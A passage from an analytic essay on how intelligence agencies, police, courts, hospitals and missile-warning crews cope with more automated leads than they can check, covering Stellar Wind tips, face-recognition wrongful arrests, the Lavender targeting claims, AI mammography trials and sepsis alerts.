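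The study's figure is also a weaker measure of the tips than it seems, because the FBI had no recorded result for half of them. Headquarters had filtered out 28 per cent as unimportant and never sent them to a field office, and field offices had reported no results for another 22 per cent. The study counted all of these as not significant. Among the tips with a recorded result, the rate was about 2.4 per cent. A second person checked each tip that an analyst rated significant, but the review doesn't describe a similar check on those that analysts rejected, so any careless errors were more likely to lower the figure than raise it.

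A second FBI study covered every email tip from August 2004 to January 2006 and found none that were significant, although many of the investigations were still under way.

### Mueller's reply

Robert Mueller, the FBI's director, told the inspector general's office that a low percentage of hits was not a good enough reason to dismiss a programme. His policy after September 11 was that "no lead goes unaddressed".

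The first remark is correct but incomplete. By the threshold formula, a lead with a 1.2 per cent chance of being real is worth checking if missing a real threat would be more than about 82 times as bad as wasting a check. Many people would say that missing a terrorist attack is far worse than that. Mueller also had reason to fear ignoring leads, since the FBI had failed to connect its own warnings about flight students in 2001.

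But the formula treats each lead separately, even though checking one takes time from another. The FBI also had to ask whether agents would have prevented more harm by spending the same hours on other leads. A policy of addressing every lead doesn't settle that question, and no published figure shows how often the FBI's other leads proved useful. The inspector general's office recommended that the FBI regularly assess whether to spend its limited resources investigating all the tips.

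The two agencies also seem to have disagreed about what a tip was for. Michael Hayden, who ran the NSA when the programme began, said the FBI treated the leads as "something certain" when they were only "narrow threads" meant to help build its knowledge. If Hayden was right, the FBI should have noted many of them in a file instead of interviewing someone.

### Tracing what a tip contributed

Mueller said it was very hard to measure an intelligence programme without "tagging" its leads and following them through each investigation. The FBI had not done this systematically. When its analysts ran the 2006 study, they decided against asking field offices how useful the tips had been, because the questions might have exposed the programme.

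According to the *Unclassified Report on the President's Surveillance Program*, by several agencies' inspectors general, the CIA did not routinely record whether the programme's reports had contributed to successful operations. Its officials said they used the reports together with other sources, so they could seldom credit a success to the reports alone. The CIA's inspector general could not determine whether the programme had been effective.

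Some of its defenders proposed benefits that would be even harder to measure. An FBI document argued that success should include plots that investigations had kept from forming. Investigations may have had this effect, but nobody can count such plots. Hayden suggested that the programme had helped to show that fewer terrorists were hidden in the United States than officials had feared. A search that finds little can be good evidence of this only if it would probably have found the terrorists had they been there.

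Researchers can avoid some of these problems by starting with known cases and working backwards. The New America Foundation, a think tank, examined 225 people the United States had charged with terrorism after September 11. According to PBS, it found that American phone metadata had helped to start 1.8 per cent of the investigations, and that NSA surveillance of all kinds had contributed to 7.5 per cent.

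This figure measures something different from the FBI's 1.2 per cent. A programme could send out thousands of useless tips and still be the source of most successful investigations, and its low hit rate might then be worth tolerating. The foundation's result suggests that Stellar Wind was not such a programme, although a study of people who were charged can miss plots that ended without charges and contributions that remained secret. The inspector general's office similarly concluded that the programme had value in some cases but generally played a limited role in the FBI's counterterrorism work.

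### Fort Hood

An overloaded agency may also check a lead too late or too quickly. On 5 November 2009, Nidal Hasan, an army psychiatrist, shot and killed 13 people at Fort Hood in Texas. FBI investigators in San Diego had already seen messages from Hasan while monitoring Anwar al-Aulaqi, the preacher later linked to the Christmas Day bombing attempt. In January 2009 they sent a lead to the FBI's terrorism task force in Washington, which did not reply until late May. An officer there had concluded that Hasan was not involved in terrorism after searching databases and reading his personnel records, but without interviewing him.

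In 2012, a commission led by William Webster, a former director of both the FBI and the CIA, reported that heavy workloads and inadequate computer systems were among the problems in the Hasan case. The San Diego team had to review a very large number of intercepted messages and did not connect Hasan's later messages with those that had prompted the lead.

This lead would count as checked. The number of completed checks is therefore a poor measure of capacity, since staff can raise it by doing less on each. Suppose that in the second row of the table, a thorough check detects 90 per cent of real threats. The office's 200 checks would find about 22. If it made 400 quick checks that detected only half of the real threats, it would find about 17, although its output would appear to have doubled.

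### Meta's reports of child abuse

Technology companies now send leads to American police on a much larger scale. They have to report child sexual abuse material they find on their services to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, which forwards the reports to police. In a 2026 trial in New Mexico, jurors heard that Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, had sent the center an overwhelming number of tips while allowing groomers to reach children, according to the legal news service MLex.

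Meta presents its volume of detections as a sign of progress. The company said it acted on 33.2 million pieces of child sexual exploitation content worldwide in the first half of 2026 and found more than 97 per cent of them before any user reported them, according to the Free Press Journal's *Meta Unveils New AI Tools To Combat Child Sexual Exploitation Online* (2026). That percentage doesn't measure how many of the detections were correct, or how many of the resulting tips police could use.

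Even an accurate tip can be hard to use if no person has looked at it. In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), a federal appeals court ruled that police should have obtained a warrant before opening images that Google's software had reported but no employee had viewed. Other appeals courts have disagreed. Where the ruling applies, if a company saves time by not having a moderator view an image, a detective may need to apply for a warrant to open it.

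Fortune (2026) reported that the New Mexico jury found Meta liable for 75,000 violations of the state's consumer protection law and ordered it to pay $375 million. Jurors had seen internal documents in which employees calculated that encrypting Messenger by default would affect the company's ability to detect and report about 7.5 million cases of abuse material. The penalty was for unfair practices, not for failing to file particular reports. Still, a company could reasonably conclude from the case that failing to file a report is riskier for it than filing a useless one.

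### Why penalties can produce too many reports

*A Theory of “Crying Wolf”* (Takáts, 2006) models a similar incentive in banking. Banks must report possible money laundering to the government, which uses the reports to decide what to investigate. In the model, if the government uncovers laundering that a bank did not report, it fines the bank, but it does not fine banks for reporting innocent customers. A bank can file a report or stay silent, but it can't convey exactly how suspicious a transaction looks.

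Let p be the probability that a transaction is laundering, I the chance that the government would uncover it without a report, F the fine and c the cost of filing. The bank does better by reporting when the expected fine is larger than the cost of filing:

p × I × F > c

The bank's threshold is therefore c / (I × F). Suppose a report costs $50 and the government would uncover 1 per cent of unreported laundering. With a fine of $100,000, the bank should report any transaction with more than a 5 per cent chance of being laundering. With a fine of $25 million, about what Riggs Bank paid for failing to file reports, it should report anything with more than a one-in-5,000 chance.

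In this model, if fines are very low, the bank doesn't examine transactions. Within a middle range, it examines them and reports only the suspicious ones. Above that range, it reports everything, and the government learns no more about where to look than if the bank had reported nothing. This outcome is worse than having no fines, because the bank still pays for the examinations and the paperwork. Therefore, as fines increase from zero, the number of successful prosecutions rises and then falls.

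The model also implies that fines should be lower for more harmful crimes. The government investigates these crimes harder, which raises I and already gives the bank more reason to report. Takáts concluded that the higher fines in the Patriot Act, which Congress passed after September 11, were intuitive but mistaken.

Takáts's American evidence is consistent with the model but doesn't prove it. Fines by the Treasury's financial crime agency for failing to file reports rose from $0.1 million in 2002 to $35 million in 2004, and the number of reports from banks grew rapidly. Prosecutions for money laundering fell, but they had peaked in 1999, before the agency began imposing these fines. Other penalties had already risen about sixfold between 1996 and 2001, so the model could still explain the fall, but a change in prosecutors' priorities could also explain it.

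Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2019), in *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks’ suspicious transaction reporting*, found that inspections led Italian banks to file more reports, and that the increase was not limited to low-quality ones. But dalla Pellegrina, Di Maio and colleagues (2022), in *Are Bankers “Crying Wolf”?*, concluded from data for 2009–2012 that Italian bankers probably reported too much. They inferred that missed cases had also become rarer, although this depended on their model because nobody can observe missed cases directly. The findings may be compatible, since pressure on banks can produce more good reports and more useless ones at the same time. Earlier research cited in the 2022 paper found that over-reporting fell and quality improved in the Netherlands, so the problem isn't inevitable.

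The same incentive can arise inside an intelligence agency if managers punish missed warnings and ignore false ones. The surge in watchlist nominations after the failed Christmas Day bombing fits this pattern. But officials had also loosened the formal standard, so fear of blame may not have been the main cause.

In Takáts's model, AI that only drafts reports could make overreporting worse. It lowers c, the cost of a report, so a bank or an analyst has even less reason to hold back a weak one. In the example with the $25 million fine, cutting that cost from $50 to $5 would lower the threshold for reporting from one in 5,000 to one in 50,000. AI that makes a bank's examinations more accurate should help, because a fine can then produce selective reporting even when examinations are more expensive. If 1 per cent of transactions are laundering and examinations are right 90 per cent of the time,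 a fine can do this only if an examination costs no more than about eight times as much as a report. At 99 per cent accuracy, the limit is about 97 times.

### Who pays for each remedy

An agency with too many leads can limit how many it accepts, make senders supply better evidence, or automate its checks. Each remedy puts the burden on different people.

Limits on submissions mostly burden the senders, including good ones. SocArXiv, a website where social scientists post papers before peer review, turned away most papers about AI for about three months from November 2025. Its director said the pause was partly meant to ease pressure on moderators (Cohen, 2026). It would have excluded careful papers along with careless ones.

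A quota for each sender is less crude than a ban on a whole topic, if senders know which of their leads are strongest. An intelligence office that can check 200 leads could give each of five detection programs a quota of 40, so each would have to submit its best. If one program's fortieth lead was much stronger than another's, the office could move part of the weaker program's quota to the stronger one. But a fixed quota would be dangerous in a crisis. If an enemy moved launchers to hundreds of airfields overnight, most of the leads might be real, and the quota would hide those above the limit.

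Asking for proof also puts the burden on the sender, but it favours senders with good evidence. The proof has to be much easier to check than to produce, as when a researcher who reports a software flaw includes a working demonstration. In the Stellar Wind case, the NSA could have supplied the frequency and length of the calls, which would have helped agents rank the tips. Secrecy would have made this harder, and the FBI would have had to clear more agents to see the details.

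Penalties for bad submissions are a weaker version of this remedy. Cole (2026) reported in May that arXiv, where scientists in many fields post papers before peer review, would ban researchers for a year if they submitted "AI slop". But someone still has to find the offending papers, and Inside Higher Ed's *Ban on Authors Who Submit AI Content “Welcome but Unenforceable”* (2026) reported doubts about whether staff could do this at such a scale. Takáts's proposed fee for every report would avoid this problem because nobody would have to judge whether a report was bad. An agency could do something similar by allowing each unit a limited number of checks and counting every report against that limit.

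Requiring proof or charging fees would not suit every source. Abdulmutallab's father had no proof that his son was planning an attack, and an agency would not want to discourage a visit like his. Strict requirements make more sense for other agencies and software, which can usually supply more detail than frightened relatives can.

Automated checking places no burden on the senders, but the agency has to build and test the checker. The benefits could be large. Suppose a checker reviews all 1,000 leads in the second row of the table and passes on 90 per cent of the real threats and 10 per cent of the false leads. Analysts would receive about 136 leads, fewer than the 200 they can check, and would find about 40 threats instead of 25. If the checker shared many of the first program's errors and passed on half of the false leads, analysts would receive more than 500 and would again have to choose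 which to check.

The less visible harm is to the victims of any real threats that the checker rejects. The FBI's filtering of Stellar Wind tips carried the same risk, because its study assumed, without testing, that the 28 per cent of tips headquarters had held back were unimportant. An agency can estimate this risk by having people check a random sample of rejected leads. If they check 300 and find no real threats, they can be about 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 per cent of the rejected leads are real. An agency that rejects 800 leads a week could still be missing up to 8 threats in that time, so it would need a much larger sample if it were looking for rare but very serious threats.

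## When a lead is treated as proof

An office with more leads than it can check may drop some, or it may act on some without checking them, with consequences for the person or place they point to. American rules try to prevent such unchecked action by requiring more evidence for more serious steps, so a tip can justify a search of records but not an arrest.

### From a tip to an FBI investigation

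An FBI assessment is an inquiry into whether a possible crime or threat deserves an investigation. GAO's *FBI Investigative Activities* (2026) describes what agents need for each step. The attorney general created a forerunner of the assessment, the "threat assessment," in 2003.

| Step | What agents need | What they may then do |
|---|---|---|
| Follow up a tip | An authorised purpose | Search records, question the person who sent the tip |
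| Assessment | An authorised purpose and a clear objective | Interview other people, use informants, watch someone in public |
| Preliminary investigation | Any allegation or information pointing to a crime or threat | Use methods such as undercover operations and polygraph tests |
| Full investigation | Specific facts that reasonably indicate a crime or threat | Use any lawful method |

An FBI assessment needs a reason but no particular factual basis, a standard the bureau's manual describes as less than "information or allegation". Agents still can't open an assessment on groundless speculation, or solely because of someone's ethnicity, religion or protected speech.

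In the manual's example, a marina owner reports that five Middle Eastern men have rented a boat for three days and asked for marine charts. That isn't enough for an assessment, since anyone renting a boat might want charts. If the men also asked the owner to circle the military bases and nuclear power plants, an assessment may be appropriate. Few holidaymakers would ask for that, so it has a much higher likelihood ratio than the request for charts.

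From 2018 to 2024 the FBI opened and closed about 127,000 assessments. About 124,000 were Type I/II, which usually start from a tip about particular people or activities, and the rest were Type III, which cover broader threats in a field office's area. Agents converted about 14 per cent of the Type I/II assessments and 6 per cent of the Type III into investigations. FBI officials told GAO that many of the leads behind assessments turn out not to be credible.

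### What a 14 per cent conversion rate can show

Agents close most assessments without going further, so assessments work as a filter. The 14 per cent that go further are not necessarily real leads, because a preliminary investigation needs only an allegation or some information, and it may find nothing. GAO did not report how many of these investigations ended in charges, so the figure can't be compared with the 1.2 per cent of Stellar Wind tips that the FBI rated significant.

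The other 86 per cent were not all harmless either. In 2020 the Justice Department's inspector general reported weaknesses in the FBI's counterterrorism assessments that may have kept it from fully investigating people who later carried out attacks.

Even if 14 per cent were the share of real threats, it would be an average. By the threshold formula, a lead with a 14 per cent chance of being real is worth assessing if a miss is more than about six times as bad as a wasted assessment. But half of the leads assessed might have had a 27 per cent chance of being real and the other half only 1 per cent. Judging whether the FBI opens too many assessments would require the conversion rate for the weakest leads it accepts.

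The FBI labels an assessment "sensitive" if it involves public officials, political candidates, journalists, academics, or religious or political organisations. These assessments need a legal review and senior approval. According to GAO's figures, agents converted 48 per cent of the roughly 1,100 sensitive Type I/II assessments. The extra review may have kept out weak leads, as a higher standard should. The cases may also have differed from other assessments to begin with, since public officials were the most common subjects and a corruption complaint may contain more detail than a typical tip.

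### Checking the people who open assessments

Nextgov/FCW's *FBI gathered intelligence on reporters, religious orgs using ‘assessment’ authority* (2026) reported that the FBI had examined more than 1,000 journalists, politicians, religious organisations and others through assessments. Some may have been crime victims rather than suspects, because the FBI uses the "sensitive" label for both. GAO had restricted its report to official use, but a journalist made it public. The Cato Institute's *FBI Assessments First Amendment Surveillance Nightmare* objects to the whole power, which it says has no basis in statute.

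GAO made the narrower criticism that the FBI relies heavily on staff to report their own breaches of the rules, although the bureau's compliance officials believe this misses many. Staff reported about 160 substantial breaches involving assessments in six years. Justice Department reviewers examined a sample of 988 assessments and tips closed with no such report, and found an insufficient purpose in about 5 per cent and unauthorised methods in about 7 per cent. The sample covered only national security cases, and the reviewers may have counted smaller errors. But if even 1 per cent of all Type I/II assessments had a serious fault, that would be more than 1,200 assessments.

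In 2023 eight of the 15 field offices that the department reviewed received the same recommendation about authorised purposes, but the FBI did not pass it on to the other offices. The FBI accepted GAO's three recommendations, including one to consider better ways of finding breaches.

None of these rules limits the number of assessments. If software produced ten times as many leads, each could still have an authorised purpose and a clear objective. A supervisor must consider each assessment an appropriate use of staff and money. This requirement is the most likely to slow agents down, and it ties the standard to how much the bureau can check.

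### Arrests after a face recognition match

Face recognition software compares a photograph, often a still from a security camera, with a database of images, such as police mug shots, and returns the faces that look most similar. Many police departments tell officers to treat the result only as a lead. To arrest someone, officers need probable cause, meaning facts that would lead a reasonable person to believe the suspect committed a crime.

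The best survey of police practice is The Washington Post's *Arrested by AI* (2025). Reporters identified 75 departments that used the software, and 40 of them shared records of arrests it had led to. Only 23 departments' records were detailed enough to show whether officers had looked for other evidence. In 15 of those departments, officers had arrested people without independent evidence connecting them to the crime, in most cases against department policy.

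These departments are not a random sample, and the survey counts one that did this once the same as one that did it every week. It therefore shows that the practice is widespread but not how often it leads police to the wrong person, and nobody knows the total number of such errors. The Washington Post's *Police seldom disclose use of facial recognition despite false arrests* (2024) had already found, from records of more than 1,000 investigations, that police rarely tell the people they arrest that they used the software.

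The *Post* counted eight wrongful arrests by January 2025, and by June 2026 CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* reported more than a dozen. According to ACLU of Georgia's *More than a dozen wrongful arrests due to police reliance*, supporters of the technology called Robert Williams's arrest an isolated mistake when he sued the Detroit police in 2021. The later cases make that claim hard to maintain, although a dozen known errors could be a small or a large share of all arrests made using facial recognition.

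Christopher Gatlin's case shows how a weak lead can look like proof. In December 2020, two men beat a security guard on a train platform near St Louis. Months later, a detective used a blurry image of one attacker, who wore a hood and a surgical mask, to search a database of more than 250,000 mug shots. The software returned several people, including Gatlin. The guard had a brain injury and said he remembered almost nothing. When he was shown six photographs, he put Gatlin's aside and pointed to another man. He picked Gatlin after a detective urged him to imagine the men in stocking caps.

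Police had no other evidence when they filed their complaint, and Gatlin spent 16 months in jail, partly because he had cut off an ankle monitor while on release. A judge later excluded the identification, and prosecutors dropped the charges. Under local policy, matches should not be the sole basis for any decision. The detectives had technically complied, because they also had a witness.

But a witness who picks the software's candidate from a set of photographs gives little independent confirmation. The software chose that person because he looks like the culprit, and the witness may choose him for the same reason. Suppose a match has a 30 per cent chance of being right, and a witness would pick the real culprit 80 per cent of the time. If the witness would pick an ordinary innocent man 10 per cent of the time, an identification raises the probability that the match is right to 77 per cent.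 If the innocent man is a close lookalike and the witness would pick him 60 per cent of the time, the probability rises only to 36 per cent.

Even a correct match may not connect anyone to a crime. In Miami, software correctly identified Jason Vernau in footage from a bank where someone had cashed a fraudulent $36,000 cheque. Vernau had been there the same day to cash a legitimate $1,500 cheque, and a bank investigator had sent police the wrong clip. Police could have caught the mistake by checking the time of the transaction.

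A lead can also come to seem more certain as people pass it on. The ACLU (2026), a civil liberties group, describes the case of Kimberlee Williams, whom police in Maryland arrested for bank fraud, and quotes a bank investigator's memo to a detective. The investigator wrote that a face recognition alert "suggested" Williams, and that comparing her arrest photographs with the bank's images then "resulted in the identification". Both steps relied on her resemblance to the person in the footage, but a detective who read only the last phrase might have assumed that the bank had found new evidence.

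Police sometimes dispute that they failed to check a lead. *Tennessee woman sues Fargo, city detective over AI-aided arrest* (Ratanpal, 2026) reports that Angela Lipps is suing the city and a detective after spending about six months in jail. Software had linked her to bank fraud in North Dakota. Fargo police said they took additional steps "independent of AI" before seeking charges, which prosecutors later dropped (The Daily Record, 2026). Face recognition can also work well as a source of leads. After the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, federal investigators used it alongside phone location data and social media posts in an inquiry that led to more than 1,200 convictions.

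### Stricter rules for police

Policies have become more explicit about the need for other evidence. In a 2024 settlement, Detroit paid Robert Williams $300,000 and agreed that officers must find independent evidence before seeking a warrant for someone AI has identified. A model policy from the Kentucky League of Cities (2025) states that face recognition "does not by itself establish probable cause" for an arrest or a search warrant.

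Similar rules had already failed to prevent some of these arrests. In a lawsuit over Jason Killinger's arrest in Reno, Nevada, his lawyers say the arresting officer testified in January 2026 that a match required corroboration and that there had been none, according to Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police*.

Courts can give the rules more force by excluding evidence and making officers pay damages. In January 2025 a Cleveland judge threw out evidence in a murder case, comparing a face recognition match to an anonymous informant's tip, which is not enough on its own for probable cause (Biometric Update's *Judge throws out Clearview facial recognition match in US murder case*). Prosecutors appealed, and the ACLU of Ohio supported the judge, arguing that police had concealed their use of face recognition when they applied for the search warrant.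 A judge who doesn't know that a lead came from software can't ask what else supports it.

ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that a federal judge in Kentucky ruled in November 2026 that the constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". Police in Florence had arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio for cheque fraud after a face recognition match, although he had not been at the bank when someone presented the cheque. The ruling only allows the suit to continue, so the detective may still show that he did more than rely on the match. Osorio's complaint says the department's own policy already treated matches only as leads.

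### AI and military targets

A court can release a wrongly arrested person and award damages for the serious harm done, but nobody can undo a mistaken air strike. The best-known claims about AI in targeting come from *‘Lavender’* (2024), the journalist Yuval Abraham's investigation for +972 Magazine and Local Call, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers.

According to these officers, the Lavender system scored people in Gaza by how likely they were to belong to the armed wings of Hamas or Islamic Jihad. At its peak early in the war, it had marked as many as 37,000 people. Intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred and judged about 90 per cent correct, and the army then approved wide use of the list. Some officers then spent about 20 seconds on each person, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. The officers also said that commanders accepted the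 deaths of up to 15 or 20 civilians in a strike on a junior militant.

The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people to attack, and said its rules required analysts to examine each target independently. Soon afterwards, the Guardian reported on a 2023 talk in which an Israeli intelligence officer described software that used known members of an armed group to find others. The officer stressed that people made the final decisions. The talk makes it more plausible that something like Lavender existed, but it does not show how carefully anyone checked the results.

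If the officers' figures are right, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people did not belong on the list. That is not an estimate of wrongful deaths, because the military did not attack everyone Lavender marked. The 10 per cent error rate is an average, and people who scored just high enough to be listed were presumably much more likely to be there by mistake.

The threshold formula weighs a mistaken strike against a missed militant. It leaves out the family and neighbours of the person in the building, who may die whether or not the identification is correct. The laws of war also require attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. In 20 seconds, a reviewer may be able to confirm that a vehicle is a tank, but can hardly confirm that a man belongs to an armed group.

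American forces have used AI to find more visible targets. In February 2024 an official at US Central Command told Bloomberg that Maven had helped to find targets for more than 85 air strikes in Iraq and Syria, and that a person checked every step that involved AI. Bloomberg also reported that soldiers in one army corps correctly identified tanks 84 per cent of the time, while Maven did so about 60 per cent of the time, and less than 30 per cent in snow. With error rates this high, the quality of the human check matters a great deal.

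### Why people skip the check

People may act on an unchecked lead because they are short of time, because they trust the software too much, or because someone in charge has decided to accept more mistakes. Each cause needs a different remedy. More staff would help if reviewers were short of time, but would achieve little if they believed all of the software's output or had orders not to look further.

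Lack of time does not seem to explain the best-documented arrests. In Gatlin's case, police showed the guard the photographs eight months after the attack, although the detectives may have had many other cases. More time would not have helped in the case of Robert Dillon of Fort Myers, Florida, if the allegations in the ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026) are true. The complaint alleges that a detective left out evidence he already had, including a search of licence plate records suggesting that Dillon's vehicles were not in the county around the time of the incident at a restaurant in Jacksonville Beach.

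There is better evidence of misplaced trust. One police report in the *Post*'s survey called an uncorroborated result a "100% match", and another stated that software had "immediately and unquestionably" identified a suspected thief. In a 2012 study that the *Post* cites, fingerprint examiners were more likely to wrongly declare a print a match when a computer had put it near the top of its list. But trust in software may not fully explain Gatlin's case, where the judge thought the detective had been too eager to solve the crime.

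Some officials seem to have decided that an officer's own comparison of two photographs is enough for an arrest. In Florence, where the *Post* found four arrests made without independent corroboration, the local prosecutor said that officers had to be free to use "common sense and available methods".

Abraham's sources gave some support to all three explanations. They described constant pressure to produce more targets. One officer said he trusted a statistical system more than a soldier who had just lost a friend. But if the army measured a 10 per cent error rate before approving the list, somebody decided to accept that rate. One source also said the number of people marked changed with how broadly the army defined a Hamas operative. The New York Times reported in December 2024 that an order on the first day of the war had let mid-ranking officers risk up to 20 civilian lives in a strike,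 which suggests that commanders had deliberately loosened other limits. The military acknowledged changing its rules after the Hamas attack but said it had followed the law.

The 20 seconds spent reviewing each name were partly a choice, not just a result of time pressure. At that speed, one person could review 37,000 names in about 206 hours. Spending an hour on each would take 100 people about nine working weeks. Commanders might have thought that too slow in a war, but if so, they were deciding how much error to accept in exchange for speed.

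An agency could separate the first two causes with an experiment. It could mix 100 leads it knew were false into reviewers' normal work, with safeguards to stop anyone acting on them. If reviewers approved 30 of the false leads when they had 20 seconds for each but only 5 when they had ten minutes, lack of time would be the main problem. If they approved 30 either way, but only 10 when told the same leads came from a colleague, they would be trusting the software too much. Without an experiment, investigators could compare busy and quiet weeks in the review logs.

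The logs would also show how often reviewers rejected a lead. If about 10 per cent of the names on a list are wrong and reviewers reject only 1 per cent, they are missing at least nine-tenths of the errors, whatever the cause.

Investigators would need dated records of orders, software settings and test results to show that someone chose to accept more error. The strongest evidence would show that a commander or police chief learned the error rate and then lowered the required score, shortened the review or left a failing procedure in place. For Lavender, the public has officers' accounts and a military denial, but not the records that could settle the dispute.

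## Machine alerts in medicine, missile warning and software security

Intelligence agencies seldom learn how many of their machine-generated leads were wrong, and they almost never learn how many threats their software missed. Doctors who screen for cancer, crews who watch for missile launches and programmers who maintain widely used software have also had to decide how far to trust machine alerts, and they have better records of the results.

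### Computer-aided detection in breast screening

Fewer than one in 100 women who have a screening mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, has a cancer that radiologists could find. European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read each mammogram, but several countries struggle to find enough radiologists, according to *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias*.

In 1998 US regulators approved the first computer-aided detection system for mammograms. It marks suspicious areas, and each mark is a lead for the radiologist to consider. Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, began paying extra for the software, and within about ten years clinics were using it on most American mammograms.

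Computer-aided detection software found cancers in tests on stored mammograms, but it did less well in clinics. Joshua Fenton and colleagues studied 43 American facilities, seven of which adopted the software, in *Influence of Computer-Aided Detection on Performance of Screening Mammography* (2007). In those seven, the share of healthy women whom radiologists correctly cleared (specificity) fell from 90.2 to 87.2 per cent, which meant about 30 more false alarms per 1,000 healthy women. Biopsies rose by about a fifth, without a clear increase in the number of cancers found.

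In *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (2015), Constance Lehman and colleagues used more than 600,000 later mammograms to check whether the software had improved. Radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 examinations both with and without it. Neither study was randomised, so the clinics that used the software may have differed in other ways. But by 2015 American clinics had been paying for it for more than a decade without good evidence that it helped patients.

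### The MASAI trial

Researchers in Sweden tested newer software much more thoroughly in the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial. Between April 2021 and December 2022, they randomly assigned almost 106,000 women to either AI-supported screening or the usual reading by two radiologists.

In the AI group, software gave each examination a score from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read those that scored 10, and one read the rest, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*. The radiologists could also use the software to help spot suspicious areas.

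*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the latest results. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, gives the figures for cancers found and workload.

| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
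| Cancers that appeared between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of known cancers found at screening) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Reading workload | 44% lower | – |

Both groups had about 15 false alarms per 1,000 women. *Augmentation or erosion* describes an earlier analysis of the first 80,033 participants, which also found a false-positive rate of 1.5 per cent in each group. The AI group's alarms included more cancers, so its precision was higher, at about 30 per cent compared with 25 per cent.

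The main test was the second row of the table, which shows what doctors call "interval cancers". These are the closest measure a screening programme has of the cancers it missed, although some are fast-growing tumours that nobody could have seen at the time. The researchers had decided in advance to accept AI-supported screening if its interval cancer rate was no more than 20 per cent above the rate with usual screening. The rate was 12 per cent lower, with a margin of error from 35 per cent lower to 18 per cent higher. The trial therefore makes a large increase in misses unlikely, but it doesn't establish a reduction.

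The rise in sensitivity is also hard to interpret. Radiologists in the AI group found about 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but interval cancers fell by only about 0.2 per 1,000. Most of the extra cancers would therefore not have been diagnosed within two years. Some would presumably have been found later, when they were harder to treat, while others might never have caused harm. The European panel leans towards a real benefit because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. That seems reasonable, but confirming it will require longer follow-up.

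Even with these doubts, MASAI gives health services a good argument for requiring less checking of each examination. In the AI group, one radiologist instead of two read most women's examinations, and nobody had to prove that a score of 3 was correct for a particular woman. The researchers followed everyone, including the women whom both the software and the radiologists had cleared, and compared the two groups' totals.

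The software alone does not account for the improvement over its predecessors. The Swedish programme already had far fewer false alarms than the American clinics, and it used AI to decide how many people should read an examination as well as to mark suspicious areas. The result also applies only to the version of the software tested. When researchers compared that version with a newer one on past examinations, the newer one gave the top score to 93.5 per cent of the cancers that screening had found, up from 87.1 per cent, but did no better on interval cancers. Upgrading is probably safe in this case, although the trial didn't test the newer version.

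### A hospital alert for sepsis

Sepsis is a reaction to infection that damages organs and can kill quickly, so hospitals want to catch it early. Epic, a large American supplier of medical records software, sold a model that scored patients' risk of sepsis. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it before outsiders had published a large test of it.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Andrew Wong and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital, about 7 per cent of which involved sepsis. At the threshold tested, the model would have raised alerts in 18 per cent of stays and still missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases. Of the stays with alerts, 12 per cent involved sepsis.

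Those figures imply a likelihood ratio of only about 2. Recall decisions in MASAI's AI group had a ratio of more than 50, although they included a radiologist's judgment and the sepsis alert did not. Doctors had also recognised many of the sepsis cases themselves. Only 7 per cent of the patients with sepsis were flagged by the model and had not been treated promptly with antibiotics.

Epic overhauled the model in 2022 and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data. A later Michigan study, *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (2024), by Fahad Kamran and colleagues, tested Epic's original model. Given two patients, the model gave the higher score to the one who developed sepsis about 87 per cent of the time when the researchers counted predictions from the whole stay. When they counted only predictions made before a doctor had ordered a blood culture,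 it did so about 53 per cent of the time, which is close to guessing. The model seems to have relied partly on signs that doctors already suspected sepsis.

Intelligence software could easily make the same mistake. If analysts order extra images of an airfield because they are worried about it, a model trained on the agency's records may learn to treat heavily photographed airfields as dangerous. Its alert would then seem to support the analysts' suspicion when it only repeated it.

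Other sepsis software has had more encouraging results. Roy Adams and colleagues (2022) studied a system called TREWS at five hospitals and found that patients were less likely to die if a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours. This comparison was not randomised either, so the patients whose doctors responded quickly may also have had better care in other ways.

### Two kinds of sensor

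Missile-warning crews can't run a trial with real attacks, so they rely on checking one kind of sensor against another. American satellites look for the heat of a rocket motor, and radars on the ground then look for the missile itself. US senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) call this "dual phenomenology" in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* and describe it as a critical feature of the system. The United States still requires two different sources to confirm an incoming missile before a retaliatory launch, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*.

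Using both radar and heat-sensing satellites helps guard against false alarms because different things cause errors in each. In 1960 a radar in Greenland reported a missile attack after picking up echoes from the moon, which doesn't give off heat like a rocket motor. Sunlight on a cloud can look like a rocket motor to a satellite, but it gives no radar echo.

The rule takes time to apply. A missile launched from the Soviet Union would have reached the United States in about 30 minutes, and radars would have detected it several minutes after the satellites did. A missile launched from a submarine could have arrived much sooner. So the military let officers take modest precautions on weaker evidence, and held a series of conferences to decide whether to go further. Hart and Goldwater counted the conferences held in the 18 months to June 1980.

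| Type of conference | Number held |
|---|---|
| Routine, to discuss an odd signal or a change to the sensors | 3,703 |
| To evaluate a possible threat to North America | 147 |
| To assess a threat with senior officers and take precautions | 4 |
| To respond to an attack, with the president | 0 |

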